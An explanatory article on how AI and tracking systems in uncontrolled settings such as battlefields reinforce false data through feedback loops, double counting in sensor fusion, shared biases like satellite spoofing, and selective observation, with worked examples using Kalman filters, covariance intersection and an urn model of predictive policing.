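# Error consolidation: how AI systems in uncontrolled environments reinforce false data, and how it can be limited

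## What error consolidation is and why uncontrolled environments invite it

Error consolidation occurs when a system reuses a false input or output and, as a result, becomes more confident in it or gives it more influence. It can happen wherever software, sensors and people use the results of one step as part of the evidence for the next. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are prone to it because many store their own conclusions, and a program that later reads the stored data often cannot tell conclusions from observations.

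Suppose a surveillance drone flies over a road and its image classifier labels a parked truck carrying flour as hostile. The label goes into a shared database without the picture. An hour later, a second program, which plans the day's flights, finds a hostile vehicle on record and sends the drone back with a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The drone raises an alarm, so the database now lists two sightings, and an officer who opens it sees a confirmed target. The second alarm resulted partly from the first label, but the database lists it as separate confirmation, and the next decision is based on both.

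"Error consolidation" is a descriptive phrase rather than a standard technical term, and different fields have their own names for parts of the process. Engineers who combine sensor readings call one part double counting, or data incest. Machine-learning researchers use "model collapse" for the degradation of models trained on generated data. Psychologists study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Fairness researchers usually speak of runaway feedback loops. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the mathematics of dynamical systems to classify feedback loops, and finds that a loop can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it. Reuse alone is therefore not the fault, since a thermostat also responds to its own effects and keeps the room steady by doing so.

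### Accumulation, propagation and reinforcement

Errors can build up in a system without a loop. In accumulation, independent errors add up. If the classifier mislabels one vehicle in twenty, a database of 1,000 vehicles will hold about 50 false labels, and none of them makes the next one more likely. In propagation, a system passes on an error unchanged. When three maps copy the truck's entry, the label on each map is as wrong and as doubtful as it was in the database.

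Reinforcement occurs when an error raises its own credibility or its own chance of recurring, as the lowered alarm threshold did in the truck example. Error consolidation is reinforcement, but accumulation and propagation contribute to it. Accumulation supplies the false entries, and propagation becomes reinforcement once somebody counts the copies as corroboration. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that when several systems feed one planning process, an error in one can "compound or cascade" through the whole.

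These errors need different remedies. Extra readings average out independent errors, while correcting a propagated error requires finding and fixing every copy. Neither remedy works well against reinforcement, and extra readings can make it worse, because each further flight with the lowered threshold is another chance to "confirm" the truck.

### A model of the loop

A one-line model captures most of this. Let e(t) be the size of the error after t passes round the loop: metres of error in a position, say, or the number of false entries in a database. Then

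e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b

where b is the new error that enters on each pass and g is the loop gain, the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks each time it goes round.

| Loop gain g | New error b | Starting error | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | settles at 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | grows without limit |
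| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.49 | 6.19 | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 7.44 | 25.96 | grows without limit |

When g is between 0 and 1, the error settles at b/(1−g). With b = 1 and g = 0.5 that is 2, so even a stable loop holds twice the error it would have if each pass started clean. The level rises steeply as g approaches 1, reaching 10 at g = 0.9 and 100 at g = 0.99. At g = 1, old errors no longer fade. If b = 0, a single error carries on at the same size, which is pure propagation. If b = 1, the total grows by 1 with each pass, which is accumulation. When g is above 1, the error grows even without new mistakes. A gain of 1.2 multiplies a single original error by about 6.2 in ten passes.

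Published models have the same structure. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), an AI system injects a fixed amount of error each period into a network of people who influence one another. Even when the AI learns nothing from the network, the network can either absorb the repeated error or amplify it without bound. In a second version, the AI also learns from the information it has helped to create. Because the model tracks many people instead of one quantity, a matrix replaces g, and a number computed from that matrix determines whether the system is stable or the error keeps growing. The paper compares this number to the basic reproduction number of an epidemic, the count of new infections each case causes. This model is also theoretical, and no field data support the comparison.

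The one-line model treats g as fixed, although in practice it changes with the weather, the enemy and the software version. It also has no delays and only one loop, while real systems have several that interact. It uses a single number for both how wrong a belief is and how certain the system is of it. In the flour truck example, only the stated certainty that the truck is hostile grows, and because certainty cannot exceed 100%, the curve flattens near the top instead of growing without limit. Thresholds add another complication, because a rising score may change nothing for nine passes and then trigger an attack on the tenth. The figures in the table illustrate the mechanism and do not measure any real system.

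### What lowers the loop gain

Checking a system's outputs against ground truth, meaning facts established independently of those outputs, lowers the gain g. If an outside check removes a fraction c of the error on every pass, the effective gain becomes g(1−c). A loop with g = 1.2 therefore becomes stable once the check removes more than one sixth of the error, which is only about 17%. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* describes a similar remedy, in which a regulator filters out enough of the AI's errors to return the system to its stable zone.

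Delaying a check sharply increases the share of the error it must remove. If the check runs only on every tenth pass, the error grows 6.2-fold between checks, and each check must remove about 84% of it to return it to its original size. A check that relies on the system's own records removes none of the error, however often it runs. The check must use independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors come from a different source than the errors in the evidence the system already holds.

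In many settings, ground truth becomes available without anyone seeking it. If a warehouse robot misreads a label and sends a parcel to the wrong bay, a worker or a scanner finds the mistake within minutes. An uncontrolled environment, of which a battlefield is the clearest example, is a setting whose conditions the designers neither fix nor fully foresee, and where the truth may be delayed, missing or falsified.

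### Decision support and the observe-orient-decide-act cycle

Much of the military AI that matters here is decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends actions to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate hand-built decision trees; developers now train them on data. According to the ICRC, the inputs include satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines several such streams, classifies targets and recommends weapons.

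The role of this software is usually described in terms of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. The pilot observes, fits the observation into a picture of the situation, chooses, acts, and then observes the result. According to Wood and colleagues, decision-support systems mostly serve the first two steps, by sifting raw intelligence and building a coherent picture from it, and also help with the third by generating and ranking courses of action.

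Old errors re-enter at the second step, when the software interprets a new image against a picture that already contains a truck labeled hostile. If the stored label affects the reading of the image, and the reading then updates the label, nothing in Boyd's scheme guarantees that an error will shrink with each pass. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier point out that traditional analysis of the cycle took trusted inputs for granted, much as early AI assumed trusted sensors and controlled environments. They write about security, and the corrupted states they describe mostly begin with an attacker, but an honest mistake in the stored picture can re-enter the cycle in the same way.

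### Why battlefields keep the truth out

The first difficulty is that feedback comes late or never. To check the label, someone would have to walk up to the truck and look under the tarpaulin, and the truck may be behind enemy lines. If a missile hits it, the evidence burns, and the database may record one hostile vehicle destroyed, which would make the false label look correct.

Opponents also try to deceive these systems and hide from them. The ICRC lists deliberate deception, along with uncertainty and volatility, among the reasons reliable data are so hard to get in war. Deception is worse than noise for this kind of loop because a good decoy produces the same wrong answer every time, often on several sensors at once, while noise varies from one look to the next. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a 2026 Military Times report that automatic targeting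 picks up less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A missed target can become entrenched as false data as easily as a false alarm can, if the system records that nothing is there and plans on that basis.

Data can mislead through volume alone, even when no one is trying to deceive. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that some units report poorly while a single sensor elsewhere may flood the data stream, leading people and computers to give that source too much weight.

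Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use, raises both b and g. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained on overhead images of flooded buildings in Houston, which would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In war, according to the ICRC, each side changes its behaviour so that the other cannot predict it, and training data can lose their value soon after the fighting starts. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that autonomous systems in conflict will fail in ways that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

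*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The system worked well with data from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right only about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data and found the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. Overconfidence is the greater concern in a feedback loop because a later stage that accepts anything scored above 80%, for instance, would accept these labels, and the usual defence of discounting doubtful inputs would not catch them. This is one official's account of one test, without sample sizes, and the angle and number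 of missiles changed at once, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

Maven is in actual use, and its figures are less dramatic. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may well have improved since.

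Makers of driverless cars deal with shift by collecting more data. They can film pedestrians from every angle, but nobody can film an adversary's missiles that way. Even with this advantage, driverless cars have reliability problems. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects weapons that use AI to have the same problems, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until conditions expose them.

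Time pressure increases the number of passes between checks. Armed forces want decision support largely because it speeds up planning, and Raghavan and Schneier note that a faster loop leaves less time for verification. The ICRC adds that automation bias is especially strong under stress, which makes the person who could provide an outside check less likely to do so.

Finally, the system's own actions alter the scene. Patrols prompted by the truck's label may make local drivers scatter when they see a drone, which looks like guilt. The data are then accurate but misleading, because the system caused the behaviour it is recording. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) calls the general effect Action Error. A neural network that learned from recorded data performs worse once it is in control, because its actions change the states it encounters. Careful calibration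 before deployment does not remove the problem. In one of the paper's comparisons, a model with unbiased calibration still distorted the signal's amplitude after deployment.

### The argument of *Losing the Loop*

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University combine these points into a warning about command. As they describe it, a more autonomous system filters and ranks information before anyone sees it, and users question the system less as it performs well. The effects of their decisions then come back through the same data systems that informed those decisions, so people infer outcomes instead of observing them. Continual validation would fix this, but it takes time, and the system was bought for its speed. Where commanders skip validation, decisions can become "reinforced by internally generated outputs rather than externally verified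 conditions", and people mistake a coherent picture for a true one.

The essay is an argument that reports no measurements, although it calls the effects on users' thinking measurable. Annett and Giordano published a second part a week later. It says that early deployments in intelligence and surveillance work have already shown machine-selected options narrowing what people consider, but it names no deployment and gives no figures. A disclaimer states that the views are their own and not those of the university or the US government. The essay also doesn't test their remedy, which includes mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, outputs that people can inspect and decision logs that they can audit.

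The reasoning is still persuasive on one point, that outside correction is likely to weaken as autonomy and tempo rise, which means c in the model falls towards zero. That alone does not make an error grow. If the system merely copies a false label that nobody corrects, the gain stays at 1 and the label becomes no more credible. The error grows only if the system adds credibility to the label each time it processes it again, which depends on how the particular system combines old conclusions with new data.

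## How tracking and data fusion become certain of a false reading

Tracking software combines old conclusions with new data by explicit formulas, so anyone can calculate how much weight an old error gains. A track is a running record of one object's estimated position, motion and identity, which systems such as radars, drones and driverless cars revise with every reading. Data fusion is the broader task of merging readings, or whole tracks, from several sources. Both weight each input by its stated uncertainty, and problems usually start when that uncertainty is set too low.

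### The Kalman filter, step by step

The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) calls ubiquitous in robotics. For an object on a straight road, the filter stores an estimated position x and a variance P, which is the expected squared error in x. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of the error, so P = 100 m² means the estimate is typically about 10 m off. Each new reading z has its own variance, R. Each cycle of the filter has four steps.

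1. **Predict.** The filter moves the estimate forward at the object's last known speed v, which gives x̄ = x + v·Δt. It also adds process noise Q, an allowance for whatever the object did in the meantime, so the variance becomes P̄ = P + Q.
2. **Compare.** It subtracts the prediction from the reading. The difference, ν = z − x̄, is the innovation, and the variance to expect in it is S = P̄ + R.
3. **Weight.** It computes the Kalman gain, K = P̄/(P̄ + R), a number between 0 and 1. (This is a different quantity from the loop gain g.)
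4. **Update.** The new estimate is x̄ + K·ν, and the new variance is (1 − K)·P̄.

If the prediction and the reading both have a variance of 100, then K is 0.5. A reading 10 m ahead of the prediction moves the estimate 5 m, and the estimate's variance falls to 50.

The formula for the estimate uses the reading z, but the formula for the variance does not. The variance therefore falls by the same amount whether the reading is 1 m or 500 m from the prediction. In effect, the filter's certainty is a count of readings weighted by their stated quality, and none of the four steps checks whether the readings agree.

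Engineers add that check as a gate. Before updating, the tracker computes ν²/S, the normalised innovation squared, and discards the reading if the result is too large. A limit of 9, known as a "three-sigma" gate, accepts readings whose innovation is within three standard deviations of zero. It admits 99.7% of valid readings if P, Q and R are right. The gate keeps out clutter and readings that belong to other objects. But its width depends on P, so a track with a falsely small variance also has too narrow a gate.

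### Two stations and one sighting

Suppose that two ground stations, A and B, both receive the drone's sighting of the parked flour truck, with a variance of 100 m². Each station stores the sighting as its own track, and then the two stations exchange tracks. If the software treats the incoming track as independent evidence, it adds the reciprocals of the variances:

1/P = 1/P_A + 1/P_B

That gives 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, so both stations now hold the same position with a variance of 50 m². A second exchange reduces it to 25 m². After five exchanges the variance is 3.1 m², which implies a typical error of 1.8 m. The actual typical error is still 10 m, because nobody has observed the truck again.

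A second drone, whose readings also have a variance of 100, then reports the truck 40 m from the stored position. The table shows how each station would treat that report. The last column shows how far the report would move the track without the gate.

| Exchanges so far | Stated variance (m²) | Three-sigma gate (m) | Kalman gain | Movement of the track (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 42.4 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
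| 1 | 50 | 36.7 | 0.33 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.5 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 30.9 | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 30.5 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

With the correct variance, the report passes the gate and moves the track 20 m. After a single exchange, the report falls outside the gate. Further exchanges barely narrow the gate, which cannot shrink below 30 m because the new reading is also noisy, but they keep lowering the gain. After five exchanges, a report 25 m away would still pass the gate but would move the track by less than a metre.

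After five exchanges, the track has the weight of 32 independent sightings, although only one took place. In the loop model, each exchange leaves the position error unchanged (a gain of 1) and doubles the stated evidence (a gain of 2). With the gate switched off, moving the track halfway to the new position would take 32 fresh readings, when one should have been enough.

If both stated variances were accurate, a gap of 40 m would occur in only about 1 in 200 pairs of sightings. One of the two is therefore probably less accurate than its stated variance implies, but the software cannot determine which. With the correct variance, it places its estimate midway between them, which is sensible when either could be wrong, but with the double-counted variance it keeps the older sighting and discards the newer one.

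*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) attributes double counting to a lack of information about the communication network, because a recipient who cannot see the network cannot tell that two messages came from the same source. According to the paper, the same overconfidence arises in belief propagation, a family of algorithms used in computer vision and error-correcting codes.

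*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulates a car and a truck that each track a van approaching a junction, then exchange and fuse their tracks. Fusion that ignores the information the tracks already share does fairly well at first. As the double counting builds up, the fused estimate becomes overconfident and new measurements correct it too little, so when the van turns left, the track overshoots the turn. This is a single simulated run, though Forsling and colleagues describe the result as typical.

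Tracks can also share errors when the trackers exchange no data. If the van brakes unexpectedly, both filters predict a position too far ahead because both assumed a steady speed. Sensors that interfere with each other also produce shared errors. Counting messages is therefore not enough to show how much independent evidence a fused track contains.

### The same clue counted five times

A tracker can get a target's identity wrong in the same way, with more serious results. Patriot batteries in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024 shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying their tracks. A tracker can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a vehicle is hostile, multiplying the existing odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the frequency of a clue among hostile vehicles divided by its frequency among all others.

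Suppose 1 vehicle in 100 on the road is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 99. The drone sees a covered load, which is four times as common among hostile vehicles as among others. The odds become 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%. If the same observation arrives in five reports and the software multiplies the odds by 4 each time, the probability rises to 14%, 39%, 72% and finally 91%, when it should have stayed at 3.9%.

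In this example the stations pass on only the clue. If they passed on their whole beliefs, they would also repeat the starting odds, which can reverse the outcome. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes the naive rule, which multiplies the received probabilities for each hypothesis and rescales them to add up to one, and warns that it causes data incest. If two stations that both hold 3.9% merge their beliefs this way, they end up at 0.16%, because the rule squares their odds, and squaring odds below one makes them smaller.

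Naive merging pushes every belief further in the direction it already leans. If the stations first put the chance that a harmless truck is hostile at 60%, their estimate rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three exchanges. If they start at 40% for a vehicle that really is hostile, their estimate falls to about 4%, and they then plan as if the vehicle were harmless, even though they have received no new evidence.

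### Filters that diverge on their own

A single filter with one sensor can get into the same state if its designers understate the noise. Suppose the tracker classifies the flour truck as parked and sets the process noise Q to zero. After 100 readings with a variance of 100 m² each, the stated variance is 1 m² and the Kalman gain is about 0.01. The truck then drives off and covers 10 m between readings. Ignoring measurement noise, the first three readings pass the gate but move the track by less than a metre in total. The gate rejects the fourth, which is nearly 40 m from the track, and every later one. The track stays in the empty parking space with a stated error of about 1 m.

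Engineers call it filter divergence when the actual error grows while the stated error stays small. The cause this time was the false assumption that the truck could not move. The readings were independent, so none were double counted.

Noise is easy to understate because many of its sources are outside the sensor. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar packet that arrives 30 milliseconds after its timestamp. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time, so treating the packet as current biases the filter's estimate and corrupts its variance. They also note that when a filter's stated certainty looks increasingly excessive, its sensors have often drifted out of alignment.

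Many sensors measure position only indirectly. A camera measures an angle, and the relation between angle and position is a curve. The extended Kalman filter replaces this curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate. If the estimate is far from the truth, the line has the wrong slope, so the filter computes the wrong gain and may make the next estimate worse. According to Gammelli and colleagues, such filters can diverge when the uncertainty is large or the curve bends sharply. They recommend good starting values and careful tuning of the noise settings, but both are hard to provide for an opponent whose manoeuvres nobody has recorded.

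### False matches in robot mapping

A robot that maps a building while working out its own position faces a related problem. It records a chain of positions linked by measurements of its own motion. Small errors in these measurements accumulate, so the map drifts. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it adds a link between the two visits, called a loop closure. A solver adjusts all the positions to minimise the sum of their squared disagreements with the links, each divided by its variance. A correct loop closure removes much of the drift, but a false one between two places that merely look alike distorts the whole map.

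For example, a robot travels down a straight 100 m corridor in ten steps of 10 m. Each step has a variance of 1 m², so the total length has a variance of 10 m². The door at the far end looks like the door at the start, and the software adds a link that treats them as the same place, with a variance of 0.1 m². The solver combines the measured distance of 100 m with the link's distance of 0 m and gets a corridor 0.99 m long. The false link outweighs the ten correct measurements because it was assigned a much smaller variance than their total. From then on, the robot compares new images with a map in which the two doors coincide, so another view of either door can support the false link.

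For this reason, Gammelli and colleagues recommend robust solvers, which reduce the influence of links that disagree strongly with the rest. One option, the Huber loss, limits the influence of an outlying link. If it is applied only to the door match, with the common threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, the mapped corridor still shrinks to about 57 m. The Tukey loss gives an extreme outlier no weight, so the corridor keeps its full length.

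However, the solver identifies outliers by comparing links with the current map. If it starts from the collapsed corridor and applies the Tukey loss to every link, it treats the ten good steps as outliers and keeps the false match. Robust solvers can also reject a true loop closure. When the robot's motion measurements have drifted much further than their stated variance allows, a correct match looks like an extreme error, and the solver discards the only link that could have repaired the map.

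### Fusing tracks when the overlap is unknown

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published covariance intersection, a way to fuse two estimates without knowing how much evidence they share. It gives them weights that add up to one:

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P·[ω·x_A/P_A + (1 − ω)·x_B/P_B]

The weight ω can be any number from 0 to 1, and the software usually uses the value that gives the smallest variance. When the estimates have several dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances, and the formulas have the same form.

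For the two stations, both variances are 100, so 1/P = ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100 = 1/100 for any ω. The variance therefore stays at 100 however many exchanges they make. The gate stays at 42.4 m, and the second drone's report moves the track 20 m if the station adds that report with an ordinary Kalman update.

If neither input understates its own variance, the fused variance from covariance intersection does not understate the error, however correlated the inputs are. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, covariance intersection may not give the tightest bound.

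*State Estimation* (2026) describes the results of covariance intersection as pessimistic, because the method treats all its inputs as fully dependent and cannot use any independent evidence they contain. Two independent sightings of the truck should give a variance of 50, but covariance intersection leaves it at 100. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) presents the larger variance as a deliberate trade-off that keeps the estimate from understating its uncertainty when the dependence between inputs is unknown.

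The loss is smaller in two dimensions when the sources complement each other. Fusion helps if one station is precise from north to south and the other from east to west. Even so, Forsling and colleagues show one such case in which the stated covariance is twice what independent sources would justify. Applying the cautious rule repeatedly can inflate the covariance further. Engineers who know part of the dependence can recover some of the loss with a variant such as split covariance intersection, which applies the rule only to the part of each estimate that may overlap.

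A more serious weakness in uncontrolled environments is that covariance intersection relies on inputs not understating their uncertainty. In one dimension, minimising the fused variance means selecting the input with the smaller stated variance. Suppose naive exchanges have already reduced station A's stated variance to 3.1 m², and station C, whose stated variance of 100 m² is accurate, then fuses its track with A's by covariance intersection. The formula gives ω = 1, so C adopts A's track along with its false certainty. One node that fuses naively can therefore spread its error through a network of nodes that use covariance intersection. Forsling and colleagues mention a version that can handle one input with understated uncertainty by adjusting the range of weights. The basic formula also doesn't check whether its inputs agree, so it will fuse two tracks 400 m apart without raising an alarm.

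### Subtracting what two stations share

Stations that know what they have in common can remove it exactly. If P_C is the variance of the shared evidence, the correct sum is

1/P = 1/P_A + 1/P_B − 1/P_C

In the truck example, everything is shared, so the result is 1/100 + 1/100 − 1/100 = 1/100. If each station then adds a reading of its own, both readings count in full, which is an advantage over covariance intersection. For identity, the software can make the same correction by dividing out the repeated clue.

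*Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) shows how easily the subtraction can fail in a network of five nodes. Nodes 3 and 4 both build on the estimates of nodes 1 and 2, and node 5 receives estimates from all four. Node 5 avoids double counting by adding the estimates from nodes 3 and 4 and subtracting those from nodes 1 and 2. If the link from node 2 to node 5 is lost, node 5 lacks an estimate it needs to subtract and can no longer remove the double counting exactly. Jamming and destroyed radios routinely break such links on a battlefield.

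Movement also makes shared evidence harder to track. Once the filters have predicted forward, the shared evidence mixes with process noise, and Forsling and colleagues point out that the simple subtraction no longer accounts for it. They consider it impossible to keep track of which sensor supplied which information in a large network of vehicles. Gammelli and colleagues suggest a less demanding compromise, in which stations exchange innovations instead of finished estimates. An innovation contains mainly what a reading added to the prediction, so innovations from different stations overlap less.

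### Testing a filter against its own readings

Software can check for false certainty without knowing the truth by comparing the size of its innovations with the variance it calculates for them. The normalised innovation squared, which is the squared innovation divided by that variance, averages 1 for a one-dimensional reading when the model is right. In the two-station example, the innovation has a true variance of 200, since the sighting and the new reading each contribute 100, but the software calculates 103. The average over many such tracks would be about 1.9, and the excess would reveal the double counting.

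A test misses part of that excess if it averages only the readings that passed the gate. This leaves out the largest disagreements, and the average falls to about 1.6. The test should include rejected readings too. Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a running average for each sensor and treating a lasting deviation as evidence of an overlooked shared error, a timing fault or a wrong noise setting.

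A failed test does not identify the cause. One common response is noise inflation, which raises the variances until they are consistent with the innovations. For the parked truck, setting Q to 100 m² keeps the Kalman gain at about 0.62, so the filter can follow the truck when it leaves. But if the truck stays parked, the variance settles at 62 m² instead of falling towards 1 m², and the estimate remains imprecise. Inflation is also a poor remedy for double counting. To cancel the halving, each station would have to add 50 m² of noise, half of the original variance, after every exchange.

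A common adaptive scheme makes the problem worse by inflating the wrong quantity. It raises R, the assumed measurement variance, for whichever sensor produces the surprising innovations. Suppose it raises the second drone's variance from 100 to 400 after the five exchanges. The gate widens to 60 m and admits the contrary report, but the gain drops below 0.01, so the report moves the track only 0.3 m.

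The other response is to restart the track after several consecutive rejections, which means the software deletes the old estimate and begins again from the new readings. With correct variances, a three-sigma gate rejects three valid readings in a row about once in 50 million attempts, so three rejections are strong evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence that the error is in the track. If an opponent is feeding the sensor false readings, a restart replaces a good track with one based on those readings.

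A restart must also reach every copy of the track. Suppose station A restarts its track at the position the second drone reported, with a variance of 100. Station B then sends its old track, which has a variance of 3.1, and A fuses the two as if they were independent. A's estimate returns to within 1.2 m of the position it had just abandoned.

### Errors that every sensor shares

Innovation tests compare a filter's readings with predictions that the filter made from earlier readings. If all the readings contain the same error, it cancels. Write each reading as

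z = truth + c + e

where c is an offset common to all the sensors and e is the individual noise. After a few updates the prediction also contains c, so subtracting it from the next reading removes c from the innovation. Whether c is zero or 40 m, the innovations are the same size, and the test passes.

Suppose ten readings, each with a variance of 100 m², share an offset of 40 m. The software calculates a fused variance of 10 m², which implies a typical error of 3.2 m, but the actual error is about 40 m. An eleventh sensor with the same variance but no offset then reports the correct position. The three-sigma gate only accepts readings within 31.5 m of the estimate, so the software rejects the only accurate one. A good decoy can similarly cause the software to reject correct evidence of an object's identity.

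A different statistic, which compares the estimate with the true position instead of the next reading, would reveal the offset at once. Engineers can compute it in simulation or on a test range, where they know the true position, but not for a truck behind enemy lines. Filters can also estimate a sensor's bias as another unknown, as Gammelli and colleagues describe, but only if some other source lacks that bias, because the filter estimates the offset from the disagreement between them.

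Satellite navigation is a common source of offsets shared by many sensors. A drone that reports a truck's position usually calculates it from its own position, so if its satellite receiver is wrong, every sighting is wrong by a similar amount. Other drones in the area may have the same error. Jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals, tends to leave a gap that the software can notice, and a filter that adds process noise through the gap will become less certain. Spoofing supplies false signals, which produce normal-looking readings of a wrong position. If the false position departs gradually from the true one, each innovation stays small and the gate admits it.

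Field measurements of either are scarce because most countries forbid transmitting interference. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports recordings from Jammertest 2024, an open test event around the Norwegian village of Bleik. As expected, jamming substantially degraded the accuracy of the satellite receiver under test, so the recordings are mainly useful as shared test data.

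*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) measured how well inexpensive receivers recognise interference at Jammertest. Accuracy was generally 99% for one type of jamming and 95% for two others. One of the four receivers fell to 87% on one type, and another fell to 50% on two types because it classified jamming as spoofing. That mistake is less harmful than the low accuracy makes it seem, since the software should disregard the receiver in either case. The dangerous mistake is to classify false signals as genuine. The percentages measure detection, not the position error of a filter that fuses satellite data with other sensors.

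As the algebra above suggests, *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) checks the satellite position against evidence that does not share the offset. It uses motion sensor data and positions calculated from Wi-Fi access points and mobile phone masts. The test data, from vehicles and Android phones, include small jumps, large jumps and gradual drift in position. Genuine satellite positions were mostly within 3 to 10 m of the true position, and the evaluation counts a position as attacked when it is more than 10 m off.

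The accuracy of the independent source limits which errors such a comparison can detect. If the phone network locates a vehicle with a standard deviation of 30 m, a three-sigma test cannot reliably flag a false satellite position until it is about 90 m from the true position. Near a front line, the phone masts may be out of action. That leaves the motion sensors, whose errors grow with the time since the last trustworthy position.

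## How a system's decisions determine the data it sees next

A system can consolidate an error even when every observation is new and correctly weighted, if its earlier conclusions decided where the sensor looked. Suppose a prediction sends a drone to one of two roads. The drone records sightings only on that road, and those sightings raise the prediction for it. The database can then give a false picture even if every entry is true, because it has no data on the other road.

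### Selecting the records and changing the world

A system's decisions affect later data by determining which outcomes are recorded and by changing the outcomes themselves. In lending, for example, Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that a bank which lends only to applicants its model favours will have repayment records only for them. Nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. If the bank instead lends to a doubtful applicant at a high interest rate, the extra cost may push the borrower into default. The default on record is then real, but the high rate helped cause it.

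When a system's decisions affect only which outcomes get recorded, someone can still check the missing ones. Errors are harder to correct when the decisions change the outcomes themselves, because finding the errors requires knowing what would have happened after a different decision. Suppose a hospital model gives each of 20 patients a 90% chance of dying, and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from all of them. If ten would have survived with treatment, the model was badly wrong. But all 20 die, so the records suggest that it slightly underestimated the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that this problem arises because doctors can alter the predicted outcome before it occurs. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model can therefore look accurate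 while doing harm.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. The useful warning then appears in the records as a false alarm.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, work out selective observation mathematically. Their simplest model makes these assumptions:

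- One police officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one of them each day.
- The officer picks the area by a weighted coin toss. The weights are the numbers of incidents on record in each area.
- The software keeps only these counts.
- An officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate.
- An area without a visit adds nothing to the record.

The fourth assumption is generous, since it rules out prejudice and mistaken arrests. The model works like an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day, the colour of a drawn ball decides where the officer goes. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another of the same colour goes in with it.

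Suppose a drone, instead of an officer, chooses between two roads with equal rates of hostile traffic and one recorded sighting each. The first new sighting is equally likely to come from either road. If it comes from A, the count is 2 to 1, and the next flight goes to A with a probability of two thirds. After two new sightings, the counts 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 each have a probability of one third. After 100, all 101 possible splits are equally likely. In the long run, road A's share of the flights settles at a fixed value, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues state the general result as a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts, which is flat when both counts are one.

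The table compares the urn with a drone that chooses its road by flipping a fair coin. In both columns, the true rates are equal and there are 100 new sightings.

| Split of the new sightings | Fair coin | Urn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each road has between 40 and 60 | 96% | 21% |
| One road has 80 or more | about 1 in a billion | 42% |

In the urn, chance produces a split of 80 to 20 or wider in two cases out of five. But an analyst who finds 80 sightings on one road and 20 on the other will rule out chance if they assume the drone watched both roads equally.

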